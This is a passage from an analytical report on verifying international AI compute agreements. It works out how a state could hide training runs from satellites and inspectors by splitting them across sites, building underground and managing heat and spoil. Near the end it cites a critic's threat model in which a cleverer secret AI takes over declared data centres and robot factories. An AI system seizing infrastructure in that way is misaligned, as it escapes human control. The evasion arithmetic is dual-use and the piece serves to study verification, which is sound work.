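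Dividing a run also creates a new signature, the traffic between sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that in a single cluster, the chips exchange these data over an internal network that outsiders can't observe. In the example above, each site would send an average of 6 billion bits a second to the others. That traffic would be unusual for a warehouse, but a foreign agency would have to tap the cable to notice it, and a state that runs its own network could refuse to explain it.

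Spreading computing across more sites helps the owner only if the chance of finding each site falls faster than the number of sites grows. The last column shows the chance of finding each site that would give searchers an even chance of finding at least one, assuming that finding one site doesn't affect the chance of finding another.

| Sites | H100s at each | IT power at each | Chance per site needed for a 50% chance overall |
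|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320,000 | 480 MW | 50% |
| 32 | 10,000 | 15 MW | 2.1% |
| 320 | 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 0.22% |
| 3,200 | 100 | 0.15 MW | 0.02% |

Splitting the computing among 320 sites instead of 32 would help the owner hide from satellites if it made each site more than ten times harder to recognise. That is quite possible, because the smaller sites would use ordinary chillers instead of cooling towers. The calculation also overstates the searchers' chances, because analysts who can't recognise one site will probably miss others built to the same design.

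Scattering a project raises the risk that somebody will talk. If ten people at each of 320 sites know what the project is for, that makes 3,200 people. Even if each has a 0.1% chance of talking, the chance that at least one does is about 96%, compared with 5% for a project with fifty such people. One informant could also describe the sites' standard design, giving analysts something to look for elsewhere, as the inflatable domes did in the search for China's missile silos.

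The need to scatter arises mainly at the 10^27 limit. A cheat who wants 10^24 FLOP can use one small site.

### When the same ability needs less computing

Better algorithms would make all these limits more permissive, and the effect could be fast. Suppose that each year developers can reach a given ability with a third of the computing they needed the year before. After four years, an ability that once took 10^27 FLOP would take

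10^27 ÷ 3^4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

A 90-day run would then need about 4,000 H100s instead of 320,000, and 6 MW of power instead of 480 MW. Satellites could hardly miss the larger site, but the smaller one, using the same type of chip, would fall below the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

Better chips would shrink the site further, but a working agreement would keep new chips away from a hidden project. It couldn't keep out new ideas, and Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether a ban on some research could slow the development of such ideas. Their analysis leaves out ordinary gaming processors. If future training can run on those, an agreement that registers only specialised AI chips wouldn't cover the hardware being used.

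### What still comes out of the ground

Building underground hides the computers and most of the equipment around them, but not the heat. Rock conducts heat too poorly to remove it. If a tunnel 100 metres down kept the rock around it 30°C warmer than the surface, even after centuries of warming the heat passing through each square metre of rock would be only about

3 × 30 ÷ 100 = 0.9 watts

where 3 is a typical conductivity for hard rock, in watts per metre per degree. Releasing 100 MW this way would take more than 100 square kilometres of tunnel.

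Air or water therefore has to carry the heat out. Removing 100 MW takes 8,300 cubic metres of air a second. If that air leaves at 10 metres a second, the outlets must have a combined area of 830 square metres, about three tennis courts, and the site needs inlets as well. Water needs much smaller openings but warms the river or lake that receives it. The electricity has to come in by cable or from a generator, which gives off its own heat and needs a fuel supply.

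These demands fall in proportion to the site's power. A 1 MW site would need outlets of only about 8 square metres, which many tunnels have for ordinary ventilation. Depth therefore hides a small site better than a large one.

Excavation is another clue. The 320,000-chip site needs about 80,000 square metres of floor. With six-metre ceilings, that means removing 480,000 cubic metres of rock, which expands by about half when broken. Trucks that carry 15 cubic metres would need 48,000 trips. A 10,000-chip site of 2,000 square metres would need about 1,200. Old images can show the spoil heaps, but a site built in existing tunnels would produce no new spoil.

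Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests that a military complex some 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing could also hide a data centre for training advanced AI. The argument is that the site is huge and heavily guarded, shows signs of underground construction and has a lake nearby for cooling. According to Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center*, the complex covers 1,500 acres, or about six square kilometres, and military experts expect it to replace the army's present command centre.

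Webster presents this as a personal opinion and says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. Everything on the list would also be true of a command bunker. Webster adds that China would conceal any evidence of a secret programme, but that argument applies equally to any guarded site in the country. Webster also thinks the lake could partly mask the heat, but a thermal satellite has its best chance of seeing a warm outflow in still water. A warm patch in the lake, or a power supply far too large for offices and bunkers, would make the idea worth taking seriously.

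### How much could a state keep back?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated how much computing a state could hide if it prepared in advance. The estimate is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario describing the agreement the group would like to see. In the scenario, the United States and China register their chips, move them to data centres that each side can audit, and together raise the limit on how capable AI may be. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and allow AI far beyond that level only in 2040. The group gives this or something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

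The estimate assumes that both sides are competent and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. Under those assumptions, China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group sees an 80% chance that the true figure is in that range. American agencies might be suspicious long before they had unambiguous evidence.

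Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, gives a rounder figure in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says that searchers would miss 1.5% of chips, which is close to the pessimistic end of the range.

A small percentage can still be a large number of chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 0.1% to 1.4% of them would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that somebody finds the site. In one branch of the scenario, a secret Chinese project has roughly 500,000 under a hydroelectric dam. It could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 58 days, enough to break every limit in the four draft agreements.

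The range looks optimistic compared with what is known about chips today. The roughly one million H100-equivalents without a known owner are about 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China is about 3%. But those figures reflect what outsiders can work out from public records, and the smuggled chips went to many buyers. Under Plan A, both governments would have customer records from the companies that design and make the chips, as well as inspectors in the factories.

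Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this access is the weak point. The plan's supporters call its checks "trustless", meaning that they work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman replies that each side must still trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the other side's first declaration of its computing, and that many of the necessary systems don't exist yet. The objection to the declaration matters most here, because if China understates its stock at the start and the customer records are incomplete, later inspections of declared sites will not reveal what was left out.

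### Would the hidden share be enough?

The argument for Plan A doesn't depend on finding every hidden site. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents do AI research, so the declared projects have 200 times as much research computing as the hidden one. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that a secret project with smuggled chips could not keep pace. Astral Codex Ten estimates that such a project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

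One reader asked the AI Futures Project why a secret project would take so long to reach superintelligence. In the scenario without a deal, developers reach it in 2031, about a year after the deal would have begun, so the secret project seems to need more than ten years to do one year's work. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power drives progress and the secret project has very little of it. If progress were simply proportional to computing power, one year's work would take 200 years, so the estimate of a little over ten must depend heavily on other factors, presumably including what the secret project can learn from everyone else.

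The secret site could learn a lot, because Plan A requires companies to publish their research. The same reader objected that almost every advance would reach it. The AI Futures Project answered that this is a main reason for the plan to restrict new algorithms and let declared data centres grow instead. Growth in inspected data centres doesn't help a cheat the way a published algorithm does. The answer works only if regulators can slow research on algorithms. According to another participant in the discussion, one of the plan's creators accepted in a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, since publication alone would not discourage research enough.

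A sudden breakthrough would be worse than a steady leak. Some critics expect researchers to discover how to train very powerful AI on modest hardware, which would make the 200-to-1 advantage irrelevant. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that such jumps have rarely come from projects with much less computing than the leaders, and that nothing in the plan makes one more likely. That is a reasonable basis for a forecast, but a weaker one for a guarantee lasting ten years or more. Astral Codex Ten concedes that agreements of this kind would become impossible once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few such computers.

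Time may work against the hidden project too. One critic, who would prefer to dismantle the chip industry altogether, thinks most AI chips break after about five years of use. If they fail at random after an average of five years, the share still working after ten is

e^(−10 ÷ 5) ≈ 14%

or about 68,000 of the original 500,000. The owner could run them less, but that would slow the project further. The same critic gives espionage a better than 70% chance of exposing a secret project. The AI Futures Project also thinks a project of that size would very likely be detected, but is less sure of it without new technology such as reliable lie detectors. One of its members puts the chance of those arriving during the pause at about two in three.

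The danger of a hidden site depends heavily on what everyone else is doing. If the world stopped making advanced chips and destroyed many of the existing ones, as the critic prefers, even a modest secret cluster might put its owners in the lead. The AI Futures Project makes this point in defence of its own Plan A, under which 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage because declared AI would be far ahead. The critic answers that Plan A creates a different danger, because a cleverer secret AI could take over the enormous data centres and robot factories that the plan allows. Without them, the AI would have to build its own where others could see.

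On the narrower question of hidden computing, the AI Futures Project has the better argument, and it implies that hidden sites are a bigger problem under stricter agreements. Plan A can tolerate a hidden site because declared projects would be ahead of it, but a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP removes that lead. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Each could pass the limit in three days or less, while everyone who kept to the agreement would stay within it.

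Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises the plan's large declared stock of computing. It argues that computing and banned techniques would pile up during a pause, and that a single project using them in secret might reach superintelligence within a week. Plan A addresses this risk by placing new data centres where the other side could destroy them if the deal broke down, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. That may deter a state from misusing a declared site, but not a hidden one, because the other side can't strike a data centre it hasn't found.
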